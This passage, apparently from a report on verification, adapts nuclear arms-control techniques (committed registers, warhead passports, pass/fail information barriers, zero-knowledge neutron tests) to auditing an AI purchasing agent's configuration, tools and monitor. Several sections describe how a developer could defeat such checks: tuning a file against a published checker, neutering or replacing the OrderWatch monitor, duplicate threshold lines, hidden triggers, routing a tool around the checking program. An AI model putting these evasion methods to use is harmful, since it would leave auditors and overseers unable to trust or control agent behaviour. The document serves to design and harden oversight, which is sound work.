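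The authors cover the country with a grid from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. That gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart. Each point has its own leaf in a Merkle tree, and its two coordinates, written together as 18 binary digits, give the path of left and right turns from the root to that leaf. The authors expected North Korea to declare 100 to 200 sites. The remaining leaves hold commitments to nothing, so an outsider cannot tell how many sites there are or where they are. North Korea would publish only the root, which its diplomats could bring to negotiations on a piece of paper.

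A leaf can also be opened in stages. The outer message gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of an inner message. The inner message lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site, and North Korea could keep it closed until shortly before an inspection. The inner message needs its own random value because a count of warheads is easy to guess.

The outer message includes two random numbers, one from North Korea and one from the inspectors. North Korea's number hides the contents, and the inspectors' number proves that the commitment is recent. If the inspectors drew their number on Monday, a commitment containing it cannot have been made before Monday. The information inside may still be old, because North Korea can copy an old declaration into a new commitment.

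Suppose the United States later suspects a site that North Korea has not yet revealed. It names the coordinates, and North Korea opens that leaf. If the leaf lists a site, the declaration was right on this point, and the inspection can take place later, as scheduled. If the leaf is empty, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to show that the location has no forbidden activity. This risk gives it a reason to declare everything from the start. However, the United States also learns from each answer whether the declaration includes a site at those coordinates, so the parties would need to limit the number of questions.

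For repeated declarations, the state signs each new commitment together with a hash of the signed one before it. Anyone who holds the latest signed commitment can detect a change to any earlier one. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had already noted that a state starting such records before any treaty exists could use them years later to document where a particular warhead had been. Both papers offer designs, but neither reports a trial with real sites.

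### A register of agents

Most of this also applies to a company that runs many agents. Each leaf represents a login or payment card that software could use, instead of a map point, and contains either the configuration of the agent that uses it or the entry "no agent". The company gives the auditor the root. With 4,096 leaves, for example, opening one takes 12 hashes.

Suppose the bank's record shows that one card paid 60 invoices between two and three in the morning. The auditor names the card, and the developer opens its leaf. If the leaf holds an agent, the outer message gives the agent's name, version and purpose, while the tool list and prompt stay in inner messages for a later stage. If the entry is "no agent", the developer has to explain who made the payments. The auditor supplies a random number for each month's register so that the developer can't resubmit last year's root, and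 chaining the monthly roots stops the developer from rewriting March's register in June. A developer that starts the chain before a regulator asks for one will already have a history to show.

The developer must also give everyone the same root, which it can do by publishing it. Otherwise it could keep one register for the auditor and another for its customers, each internally consistent.

Unlike the map, a list of logins can be incomplete. North Korea's territory is finite and known, so any site inside it falls on some leaf, but an agent running on a login that nobody listed has no leaf to open. Finding such agents takes separate searches.

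### The warhead passport

Monthly roots can miss temporary changes. If the developer compiles the register on the last day of the month, it would not show that an engineer had raised the threshold to $5,000 for a week mid-month. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025, co-written with Daniil Zhukov) closes the equivalent gap for warheads by requiring a commitment for every event.

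Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries that record its movements, repairs and eventual dismantlement. An entry has fields for the time, the place, the warhead's status, the operation, the people responsible, certain components and the hash of the previous entry. The owner hashes each field with a separate random value, builds a Merkle tree over the fields, and sends the root to the other country as a commitment as soon as the event occurs. The owner also attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the entry obeys the treaty's rules. Until the owner opens a commitment, the other country cannot tell which commitments belong to the same warhead, or how many warheads there are.

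At agreed intervals, each country picks some of the other's commitments and names the fields it wants to see. Opening these fields can reveal more than their contents. In one of Perry's examples, Russia asks about an entry, and the United States reveals the link to the previous entry and that the current one records maintenance at Pantex, in Texas. Russia then also knows where the warhead was at the previous entry, because the treaty's rules allow only certain changes between consecutive entries.

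The commitments require little computation or storage. Over 100 trials on a rented server, Perry measured an average of 157 milliseconds to commit to an entry, 591 to prepare the proof for an opening and 77 to check it. Storing the commitments and openings for 10,000 entries a day over 30 years would take about 22.3 gigabytes. A research team that included both authors demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

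Two of the design's choices deserve caution. The owner derives all its random values from one secret key, which saves storage, but anyone who stole that key could start guessing the contents of every entry ever made. The passport also joins the outputs of an American and a Russian hash function end to end. This keeps the commitment binding as long as either function resists collisions, but if either one leaked its input, the other could not keep that input secret.

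A passport for the purchasing agent would gain an entry each time the configuration changed, listing the version, threshold, tools, monitor settings and the name of the person who made the change. The $5,000 week would then appear as two entries. To hide it, the developer would have to omit both, and the file on the server would match no entry in the chain for seven days. The inference problem also applies here. If an opening shows that version 17 differs from version 16 only in its prompt, revealing the threshold in one reveals it in the other. Even if every entry stays closed, a competitor can tell from the timing of the commitments how often the developer changes its product.

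### How many entries to open

Opening every entry would reveal the whole register, so the auditor opens a sample. If a share p of the entries break the rule and the auditor opens n entries at random, the chance of finding no violations is about (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the sampled payments. If 5% of the entries in a large register break the rule, the auditor must open at least 59 to have a 95% chance of finding a violation, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.0485.

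| Share of entries that break the rule | Random openings needed to find one with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Once a register is large, its size hardly affects how many entries must be opened. A register of 50,000 entries and one of five million both need 59 openings, while one of 200 needs 51. A clean sample of 59 supports the statement that fewer than 5% of entries are bad, which is much weaker than claim 1.

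These figures assume that the developer has no influence over the draw. A developer that chooses which entries to open can pick 59 clean ones, which reduces the probability of detection to zero. If the developer's computer draws the "random" numbers, the developer can repeat the draw in private until the sample is clean. With 5% of entries bad, that takes about 21 attempts on average. The auditor must therefore choose the entries, and only after the developer has committed. Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to reveal its sites in its own order, starting with those that foreign intelligence already knows about. Inspecting sites in that order would reveal little about the rest. A refusal to open a chosen entry also has to count as a violation, because otherwise the developer can claim to have lost the random value for any bad entry the auditor chooses.

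Developers, in turn, worry that an auditor free to choose entries might pick those of the most interesting customers. A public source of random numbers that neither side controls addresses both problems. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, give an example with missile silos. A state with 300 silos promises to keep at least 200 of them empty. It publishes a numbered list of 200 hashes, each made from the name of an empty silo and a random number. On the evening before a date fixed in advance, a service at the University of Chile publishes a 512-bit random value, which anyone can convert into two numbers between 1 and 200. In the example these are 142 and 138. The state reveals both entries, everyone checks the hashes, and another bit of the random value selects silo D-96, which the state must open the next day in view of commercial satellites.

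Revealing two entries rather than one is meant to discourage the state from listing the same silo twice, but it is a weak test for duplicates. If the state had only 100 empty silos and listed each twice, a draw of two different entries would expose a pair about once in 200 times. The treaty escrow avoids this problem because every place on the map has exactly one leaf. The printed example also cuts each hash to eight characters, and a real list would need longer ones. There are only about 4.3 billion possible hashes of that length, so an ordinary computer could within minutes find a substitute entry that matches a published hash.

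The one-day interval works because removing the warheads from a missile in its silo takes at least several hours, and removing the missile takes several more. An engineer can replace a configuration file in seconds, so for a live agent the auditor would have to draw a sample and inspect it almost at the same moment, or else sample past entries, which the developer can no longer change.

### False data and idle files

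A commitment guarantees that the data have not changed since a certain date, but not that they were true to begin with. North Korea could commit to a false inventory for a real site, and only inspectors at the site would notice. Perry's passports also depend on the accuracy of the inventory databases that the United States and Russia already keep. Perry argues that both countries have strong reasons to keep these accurate. A state with a second, false set of books risks losing track of real warheads, and satellites or intercepted signals may expose the difference.

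That argument is weaker for software. The developer's engineers also need accurate records, if only to know which version to restore after a fault. But a false register of purchasing agents is easy to maintain and creates no risk of losing track of a warhead. Satellites also can't observe the approval threshold set on a server.

Neither a commitment nor a signature shows that a configuration file is in use. Catching a developer that runs the agent from a different file requires comparing the running system with the commitment.

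### Binding an agent's identity to its tools

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes such a comparison for tool lists. Agents can now add tools while they run, for instance from a plugin marketplace, and their login credentials stay valid. An agent whose owner approved it to write and test code might add a web browser without anyone having to approve the change.

Zhou's remedy is to add a hash of the agent's complete tool list to its certificate, the signed document that ties the agent's name to a public key. The list includes each tool's version, permissions and code hash. Whenever the agent requests access, a checking program hashes its current tool list and refuses access if the result differs from the hash in the certificate. If the purchasing agent gained a fifth tool, it would lose access to the payment system until someone with authority signed a new certificate.

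The check is fast. On a laptop-class processor, hashing a list of ten tools took 5.1 microseconds, and a list of 100 took 51.6. The full procedure, including certificate checks and logging, added about 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call, which typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. In a test with five agents and real calls to a language model, it added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute. The system caught all seven staged attacks, including an added tool and a tool with altered code, but Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 3.3% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the register.

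In this basic version, whoever checks the hash has to see the whole tool list. Zhou also built a version with a different kind of signature that lets the agent reveal only selected parts of its certificate. Checking this version's certificate takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as checking the basic one.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, puts a spending limit into the certificate too. A person signs a statement that lists what the agent may do and includes the most it may spend on its own, an expiry date, and a hash of the full policy. For the purchasing agent, the certificate could show a limit of $500 while the hashed policy sets a limit of $350. A short policy would need a random value in that hash, for the same reason as the 20 permissions.

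Zhou acknowledges several limits. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier could rewrite `compare_quotes` to favour its own products without changing the hash. A tool that runs arbitrary code appears on the list as a single entry, however much the agent can do with it. The scheme also assumes that the people and organisations who sign certificates are honest, and for the purchasing agent, the signer might well be the developer.

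Finally, the checking program must cover every tool the agent has. In one of Zhou's demonstrations, the program sits between the agent and its four tools and inspects each call. A developer that controls the server could connect a fifth tool by a route that bypasses the program, which would keep approving calls to the other four.

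## Information barriers that report only pass or fail

Opening a commitment to prove claim 1 discloses the exact approval threshold. An information barrier avoids this by letting equipment read the secret data in the auditor's place and release only an agreed result, usually pass or fail. Weapons laboratories have been building such equipment for warheads since the late 1980s.

### From the detector to the light

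The plutonium and uranium in a warhead give off gamma rays that a detector can pick up through a closed container. The spectrum, a count of the rays at each energy, depends on which isotopes are inside, the amount of each, and how the material is arranged. An inspector who saw the spectrum could work out parts of the design.

MacArthur and Wolford (2001), in *Information Barriers and Authentication*, describe the usual way to keep a measurement secret. Detectors and computers sit inside a protective shell. The computers calculate a secret value, such as the mass of plutonium in an item, and compare it with a non-secret threshold that both sides have agreed on. Only the result leaves the shell, through a one-way connection to a panel that shows a green light if the item meets the threshold and a red light if it doesn't.

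American researchers built an attribute-checking system, AMS/IB, to support the Trilateral Initiative. It measured six attributes, with four computers collecting data and a fifth combining them. For a demonstration to Russian visitors, the Americans set the mass threshold at 500 grams. The United States had already disclosed that all its plutonium weapon cores contain at least that much, so a pass revealed nothing new about the mass. Other thresholds can reveal more. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that attributes have to describe real warheads, so the list of attributes may itself be sensitive.

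The device Britain and Norway developed together checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. Its developers tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay, in Scotland, in 2012, and improved the analysis afterwards. They also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in low-level assembly code, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. The UK-Norway Initiative stresses that the device is a research tool and would be difficult to use in real inspections.

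A template system compares the item with a reference warhead instead. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe one called TRIS, built at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. A measurement passes through it like this:

1. Gamma rays strike a sodium-iodide crystal, and an analyser sorts the resulting pulses by energy into a spectrum.
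2. A computer on the "red" side, which handles the secrets, calibrates the energy scale against two known peaks from thorium, subtracts the background radiation and merges the spectrum into 17 channels.
3. The red computer compares the 17 values with the stored template. It allows for random noise and for normal variation between warheads of one type. A mismatch score below 4 counts as a match.
4. The red computer sends a message code, which is just a whole number, as light through a pinhole in a steel plate.
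5. A second computer, on the "black" side, looks up the code in a fixed list and displays the corresponding message.

The black computer never receives a spectrum, so a single fault on the red side should not put one on the display.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) notes that template checks can use simpler detectors and take minutes where attribute checks may take hours. Their drawback is that someone has to store the secret template. TRIS signs the template with a key made from two random numbers, one from each side, so that neither side alone can work out the key and sign a substitute.

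Attribute checking and template matching can share hardware. Kütt and Glaser class CIVET, an early system from Brookhaven National Laboratory, as an attribute system. A joint US–UK report from the National Nuclear Security Administration says CIVET matched templates but could have checked attributes with different software.

### Both sides want the last look

MacArthur and Wolford insist that a useful barrier must satisfy both the host, who fears a hidden channel that leaks the design, and the inspector, who fears a hidden switch that makes the barrier report a pass whatever is in the container.

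Seager and colleagues treat secrecy as the more important requirement and conclude that the host must supply the equipment. Buying it from a neutral supplier doesn't help much. Brotz (2019), in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, counts equipment as host-provided if the host was the last party to have sole control of it. Each side therefore wants to be the last to inspect the equipment privately, but only one can be. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) observes that the host's own certification work is a good opportunity to cheat, because the work may involve taking the equipment apart with no inspector present.

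Examining the device afterwards would help the inspector, but the host will usually forbid it once the device has measured something classified. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues explain in a paper in the workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (INMM, 2014) that a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip, might act only during the real inspection, perhaps at a certain temperature. Some Trojans alter only the chemical treatment of the silicon and leave the visible wiring unchanged. The device could therefore pass every test beforehand and still give a false result during the inspection.

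MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way for both sides to gain confidence in a measurement device they design together. The host certifies several copies, and the inspector then chooses at random which copy to use and which to take home and dismantle. This assures the host that it has certified any copy the inspector picks, and assures the inspector that the host couldn't predict the choice.

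How much this helps depends on the number of copies. Suppose the host prepares ten, the inspector uses one and takes one home, and dismantling always reveals tampering. A host that alters all ten is certain to be caught. If it alters five, the chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and takes home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the inspector takes five copies home, the host does best by altering only one, which works 10% of the time. These odds are useful against a host that fears exposure, but they don't guarantee detection, and the host's chances improve if the laboratory can miss a Trojan.

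The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without settling the question. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), its working group preferred a similar arrangement, in which the states would build several copies of the system and the International Atomic Energy Agency would take a sample away for review. The alternative was for the agency to build the system and the states to review it, which might have taken 18 months.

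Kütt and Glaser judged in 2019 that, after some thirty years of work, nobody had successfully demonstrated a system that hosts would accept for measurements on classified items and that also gave inspectors high confidence in the result. TRIS had been used in joint US–UK measurement campaigns, some of them on real warheads or components, but those two countries, unlike rivals, may legally share such secrets. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's report, their agreement would still protect the information if a technique failed.

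### An Apple IIe as an inspection instrument

Kütt and Glaser blamed the impasse on distrust of the electronics, so they built a prototype that runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in current processors.

Two added circuit cards power a sodium-iodide detector and convert its pulses into numbers. The computer records 262,144 counts, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate of about 2,000 a second. It sorts them into 256 channels, corrects the energy scale using a thorium peak, and merges the channels into 12 broad energy bins. It then compares the measured count in each bin, Mᵢ, with the template's count, Tᵢ, using a chi-squared test:

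χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over the 12 bins

If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin, random variation will typically move the measurement by about 100 counts either way, which adds 1 to the score. An excess of 1,000 counts adds 100. A genuine item should therefore score around a dozen if noise is the only difference, while a change in the material can raise the score far higher.

In the test, a cobalt-60 source represented the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby represented a fake. Across 150 measurements of each, the two sets of scores were clearly separate. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set the pass mark at 100, but treaty partners would have to negotiate it.

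The barrier is simple enough to inspect. Enthusiasts have photographed its 6502 processor, mapped the circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. The barrier's software is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for each side to check every instruction. The chip's age also helps, because it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s hid a flaw in a home-computer processor to defeat a warhead inspection decades later.

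That argument holds only if the chip really is old. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could install a new, altered one in a convincing package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for substitutes with high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or to establish where the parts came from, but the 2019 work did neither. The added cards also contain parts that are less well understood than the processor, including a ready-made high-voltage module. The tests showed that an Apple IIe can do the arithmetic, but they used weak laboratory sources and didn't establish whether a weapons laboratory would allow the computer near a warhead.

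### Designs since 2019

More recent work has tried to divide control of the device or simplify it further. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) replace the microprocessor with a chip whose logic circuits engineers can configure for the task, which leaves fewer unused functions to exploit. The same hardware can serve different detectors, so the parties would not have to examine a new device for each type of measurement.

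In their next design, described in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), the host provides the red-side hardware and the inspector provides the program that runs on it. Each party also brings its own black side to receive the result. This gives the host control of the physical parts that could leak and the inspector control of the calculation. A host could still build hardware that runs the inspector's program incorrectly, so the inspector also has to examine the hardware. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that makes this easier by putting the red and black sides in separate enclosures and turning the circuit boards so that X-rays can show them clearly.

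Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), a team from MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, use no software in their information barrier. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, they argue that vintage computers reduce the problem but don't remove it, because both sides still have to authenticate a stored program. Their circuit has about 500 separate components, such as resistors and transistors, which an inspector can X-ray or cut open. The raw detector signal passes through only 15 of them.

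The method sends neutrons through the item and times their arrival. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so fewer arrive at the corresponding times. The circuit counts neutrons in one time window where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and another where it doesn't, and ignores the rest. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake item. The difference was about six times the measurement uncertainty.

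This barrier displays counts, which reveal more than a pass or fail. The team therefore relies on a second safeguard, a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, to keep the inspector from working out the design from the counts. The tests did not cover fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. The team also did not define how to certify the components, or deal with tampering in the detector, cables and power supply.

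For the equipment itself, Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply n copies and the host take apart all but two. They give the probability of an undetected substitution as 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2.2% for ten copies, which is the chance that two altered copies are the two left intact. A single altered copy among ten would be left intact 20% of the time, so the 2.2% figure applies only if cheating requires both remaining copies to be altered. No state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of a warhead under an agreement with another state, so Kütt and Glaser's standard remains unmet.

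### A checking program for the purchasing agent

The equivalent for the purchasing agent is much cheaper to build. It needs no detector, because the secret is already a file. A small program reads the configuration and prints one word:

```python
ALLOWED = {"search_catalogue", "compare_quotes",
           "place_order", "pay_invoice"}

def check(c):
    return (0 <= c.approval.required_above_usd <= 500
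            and set(c.tools) <= ALLOWED
            and c.monitor.name == "OrderWatch"
            and c.monitor.screens == "all_actions"
            and c.monitor.if_monitor_fails == "halt"
            and c.logging == "all_actions")

print("PASS" if check(load_config()) else "FAIL")
```

The auditor should write the program, since they have to believe its answer. The developer should read every line and reject anything that goes beyond the agreed task. Brotz gives the same rule for treaty equipment, which should have the agreed functions and no others. Both sides then build the program from the same source, check that the resulting files have the same hash, and sign it.

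The developer should supply the machine, because it will hold the prompt and price ceilings. A new laptop with its wireless hardware removed would do. As in Sandia's split design, each side could attach its own simple display so that neither has to trust the other's.

The developer tests for leaks by running the program on invented files and recording everything it outputs. The answer should appear after a fixed delay, say ten seconds, whatever the file contains. Every error should produce only "FAIL", since an ordinary error message may quote the line that caused it. After the inspection, the developer keeps or destroys the laptop, as a weapons laboratory would.

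The auditor brings test files with known answers. These files include thresholds of $499, $500 and $501, a fifth tool, and a monitor set to continue after a failure. One file should contain two threshold lines, $350 followed by $5,000. If the checker uses the first line and the agent uses the last, the file can pass while the agent lets through payments of $4,000. The checker must either reject duplicates or load the file with the same code as the agent.

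Correct answers on test files don't rule out a hidden switch. The developer could alter the laptop so that it prints "PASS" whenever a file contains, for instance, three spaces after the word "buyer", and put those spaces only in the real file. This kind of Trojan stays inactive until the real inspection. Differential fuzz testing, which feeds many varied inputs to two systems and compares their behaviour, can expose careless tampering. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 follow-up that applies the technique to gamma-ray detectors. But random inputs are unlikely to include a trigger chosen to be rare.

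TRIS uses another defence, in which the inspector types in a fresh key, the device hashes its own software together with that key, and the inspector compares the result with one from a trusted copy. Because the key is new, the device can't replay an old hash, but it could keep a clean copy of the software for hashing while running an altered one. The auditor would therefore also want to choose the laptop at random from several and take others away to examine. Trusted execution environments can attest to the code they have loaded, which could let the auditor check the software without dismantling laptops.

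The auditor also needs to know that the developer loaded the right file. If the developer has committed to its configuration, the checker can take the secret random value used in the commitment as a second input, recompute the commitment and print "FAIL" if it doesn't match. A pass then shows that the checker read the committed file, though the server may still be running a different one.

### What ten answers give away

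A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information on average. How much the auditor actually learns depends on what they already believed, which is why *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) proposes measuring privacy by what the inspector learns, given their prior knowledge. If the auditor thinks a "yes" has probability p, the expected information in bits is:

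I = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this equals 1. If the auditor is already 95% sure that the agent will pass, it is only 0.29.

Each pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit, but an auditor who chooses the questions can combine the answers to work out a confidential value. Suppose the auditor knows only that the approval threshold is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $1,023. Ten questions are enough to find it, because there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities. The auditor asks whether the threshold is at least $512 (no), $256 (yes), $384 (no), $320 (yes), $352 (no), $336 (yes), $344 (yes), $348 (yes), $350 (yes) and $351 (no), which leaves only $350. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the answers form 0101011110, or 350 in binary. Seven questions would be enough to find OrderWatch's 0.82 cut-off if the auditor knows that it has two decimal places and lies between 0 and 1.

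A pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit on average, but a lucky guess can reveal far more. An auditor who asks whether the hidden number is exactly $350 will usually learn almost nothing, but a "yes" reveals the number.

The safest arrangement is for the checker to run the same test every time. If it only ever tests whether a threshold is at most $500, twelve monthly passes reveal only that the threshold met that requirement at each check. The developer can also have the program combine all three claims into one pass-or-fail result. Separate results for the three claims would have eight possible patterns and could reveal up to three bits. They would also show which claim had failed, which an auditor may reasonably want to know, so the parties have to decide whether that is worth the extra disclosure.

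Limiting the number of questions each auditor can ask is not enough when a developer has many customers. Three customers might each ask a single fixed question, with one requiring approval above $500, another above $400 and the third above $300. If the developer passes the first two checks and fails the third, the customers can work out by sharing their results that the threshold is above $300 and no higher than $400. The developer should therefore count questions across all its auditors or offer every customer the same check.

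### Tuning the file to the test

Fixed questions protect the developer's secrets, but a dishonest developer can run the published program in private as often as it likes and adjust the file until it passes.

The checker above would pass the purchasing agent even after any of the following changes. The developer could raise `block_above_score` to 1.0, so that OrderWatch screens every action but never blocks one. It could replace OrderWatch with an empty program of the same name. Or it could keep the four approved tool names but rewrite `place_order` so that it can send money to any account.

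Keeping the questions secret would make tuning harder, but the developer could not certify the program without knowing what it might reveal. Drawing a few questions at random from an agreed pool doesn't help much either. If the pool has 40 conditions and the file breaks one, a draw of five would find the violation only 12.5% of the time. Since the developer has already accepted all 40, the program might as well test them all and print one combined answer, which would catch the violation every time and still reveal no more than one bit on average.

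The better response to a known loophole is to widen the test. Kowitt and colleagues did this with their second time window, whose count would expose a cheat who replaced the uranium-235 with a material that absorbs neutrons at all energies. The first window alone would have missed the substitution. For the purchasing agent, the auditor could add a maximum blocking score and require the approved hash of each tool's code and of OrderWatch. Each addition closes a known loophole, but more checks will fail when the developer makes an innocent update. A hash would also show that OrderWatch is the approved version, but the auditor would have to test that version on invoices to find out whether it gives a fraudulent one a score above 0.82.

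## Zero-knowledge comparison of nuclear warheads

An information barrier records a warhead's secrets and then hides them, so both the host and the inspector worry about its equipment. In 2012, Glaser and colleagues proposed comparing warheads without recording the secrets. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

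### Two bags of marbles

An ordinary proof usually reveals more than the fact it establishes. For example, the natural way to prove that 8,633 is not prime is to write it as 89 × 97, which also reveals its factors. Cryptographers found in the 1980s that a prover can avoid revealing this extra information by answering a verifier's random challenges instead of handing over a written proof.

Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number.

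1. Out of Bob's sight, Alice sets out ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine of the pairs and counts the marbles. The two buckets in each pair should match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets and accepts the proof if the totals are equal.

Suppose the bags really hold 30 and 40 marbles. To cheat, Alice has to start one bucket in a pair with ten more marbles than the other, and Bob will notice unless that is the pair he leaves uncounted. She has a one in ten chance of escaping detection if she rigs one pair, but if she rigs two, Bob is certain to find at least one.

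Bob learns almost nothing about the bags because he sees their contents only after Alice has mixed in a random number of other marbles. Suppose each bag holds at most 100 marbles and Alice fills each bucket with a random number of marbles from 0 to 9,999. A final count of 5,437 is then equally likely whether the bag held 3 marbles or 97. Bob can narrow down the bag's contents only if the count is below 100 or above 9,999. This happens 1% of the time, and Alice can make it rarer by using more marbles in the buckets.

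Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes a later version without the spare buckets. Alice says that her two cups hold N marbles each and that she has already put 100 − N marbles in each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, and each bucket should then hold exactly 100 marbles. He learns nothing about N, because he already knew that the total would be 100 if Alice was honest. If the cups hold different numbers and Alice has filled the buckets to match, Bob has a 50% chance of choosing the pairing that exposes her.

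### From marbles to neutrons

The warhead protocol follows the second version. The host places an item between a beam of fast neutrons and an array of detectors. Dense parts of the item stop more neutrons, so the counts form an image, called a radiograph, that would reveal the design. The 2012 proposal hid the image by starting each detector at a random value, but it relied on a hypothetical detector. The following year, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, switched to bubble detectors, which already existed.

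A bubble detector is a tube of gel filled with droplets of superheated liquid. When a neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can burst into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so one tube can record the total from two exposures. Applying pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets so the tube can be reused. The tube contains no electronics for either side to tamper with.

Before the inspection, the host partly fills each detector by exposing it to neutrons. This preload is the complement of the count the host expects from a genuine warhead:

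N_pre + N_exp = N_max

N_max is the count the detector would record with nothing in the beam, and both sides know it. Suppose it is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 380 bubbles in a particular detector. The host preloads that detector with 620. An inspection then goes like this:

1. The inspector picks one or more reference warheads at random from a deployment site. Both sides escort them, in sealed containers, to the place where the host will present the other items.
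2. The host, alone, preloads a set of detectors for each item and covers them so that nobody can count the bubbles.
3. The inspector chooses the angle of the items and decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which item.
4. The host exposes the items to the beam, while each side measures the beam with its own instrument.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If every item is genuine, every detector shows about 1,000, and the image is flat.

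The preload has to vary randomly, as neutron counts do. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, so a count that averages 1,000 has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. If the host preloaded exactly 620 bubbles every time, only the warhead's 380 would fluctuate, and an inspector who collected enough counts could work out the 380 from their scatter. Preloading with a neutron beam produces the right scatter, because the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count. If the host is honest, the inspector therefore sees random numbers with a mean of 1,000, which anyone could generate without access to the warhead.

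Simulations suggested that the images would be sensitive enough to reveal cheating. In their 2014 paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser and colleagues modelled a test ball in which the host had replaced tungsten rings with lead. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine items, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the fake more than 99% of the time. They also simulated removing 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, from one side of the ball, and the loss showed up in the image.

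### Why cheating usually fails

Suppose the host keeps a real warhead and submits a fake that lets through 500 neutron counts instead of 380, along with a preload of 500 to match the fake. If the inspector puts that preload behind the fake and the genuine preload behind the reference, both counts come to 1,000 and the fake passes. If the inspector swaps the preloads, the reference shows 880 and the fake 1,120, each nearly four standard deviations from 1,000. The host can't predict the inspector's choice, so with two items the trick fails half the time.

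A subtler host could set both preloads to 560, halfway between the two values. The counts would then be 940 and 1,060, which might look like chance variation. But after ten rounds the totals would be 9,400 and 10,600, while the inspector expects 10,000 for each, with a standard deviation of 100.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) extended the argument to n items, one of which is the reference. The host submits s fakes. Let β be the largest chance that an item passes with a mismatched preload, at an angle and neutron energy suited to exposing the difference.

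- If the number of fake preloads is not s, at least one item is sure to have the wrong preload, and the host escapes with probability at most β.
- If the host supplies exactly s fake preloads, the inspector can distribute them in C(n, s) equally likely ways, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Only one of these puts every fake preload behind a fake. Any other creates a mismatch, which passes with probability at most β.

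The second strategy is better for the host, and its chance of escaping is

P(escape) ≤ 1/C(n, s) + (1 − 1/C(n, s)) × β

The host wants C(n, s) to be small. Because the reference is genuine, s can be anything from 1 to n − 1, and C(n, s) is smallest at the two ends of that range, where it equals n. So whatever the host does,

P(escape) ≤ 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β

With ten items and β = 0.1, this gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, the figure that Philippe and colleagues publish. The bound is the same whether a host fakes one inspected warhead or all nine, so a host willing to cheat has no reason to fake fewer than nine. The bound is also conservative, because when the pairing is wrong, at least two items have the wrong preload, one fake and one genuine. If the two results are independent, both pass with a probability of at most 0.01, which lowers the total to about 11%.

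Each further round multiplies the host's chances by the same factor, provided that the inspector draws a new assignment and the host prepares new preloads. With β still at 0.1, the bound falls as follows:

| Items, including the reference | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 30% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 19% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
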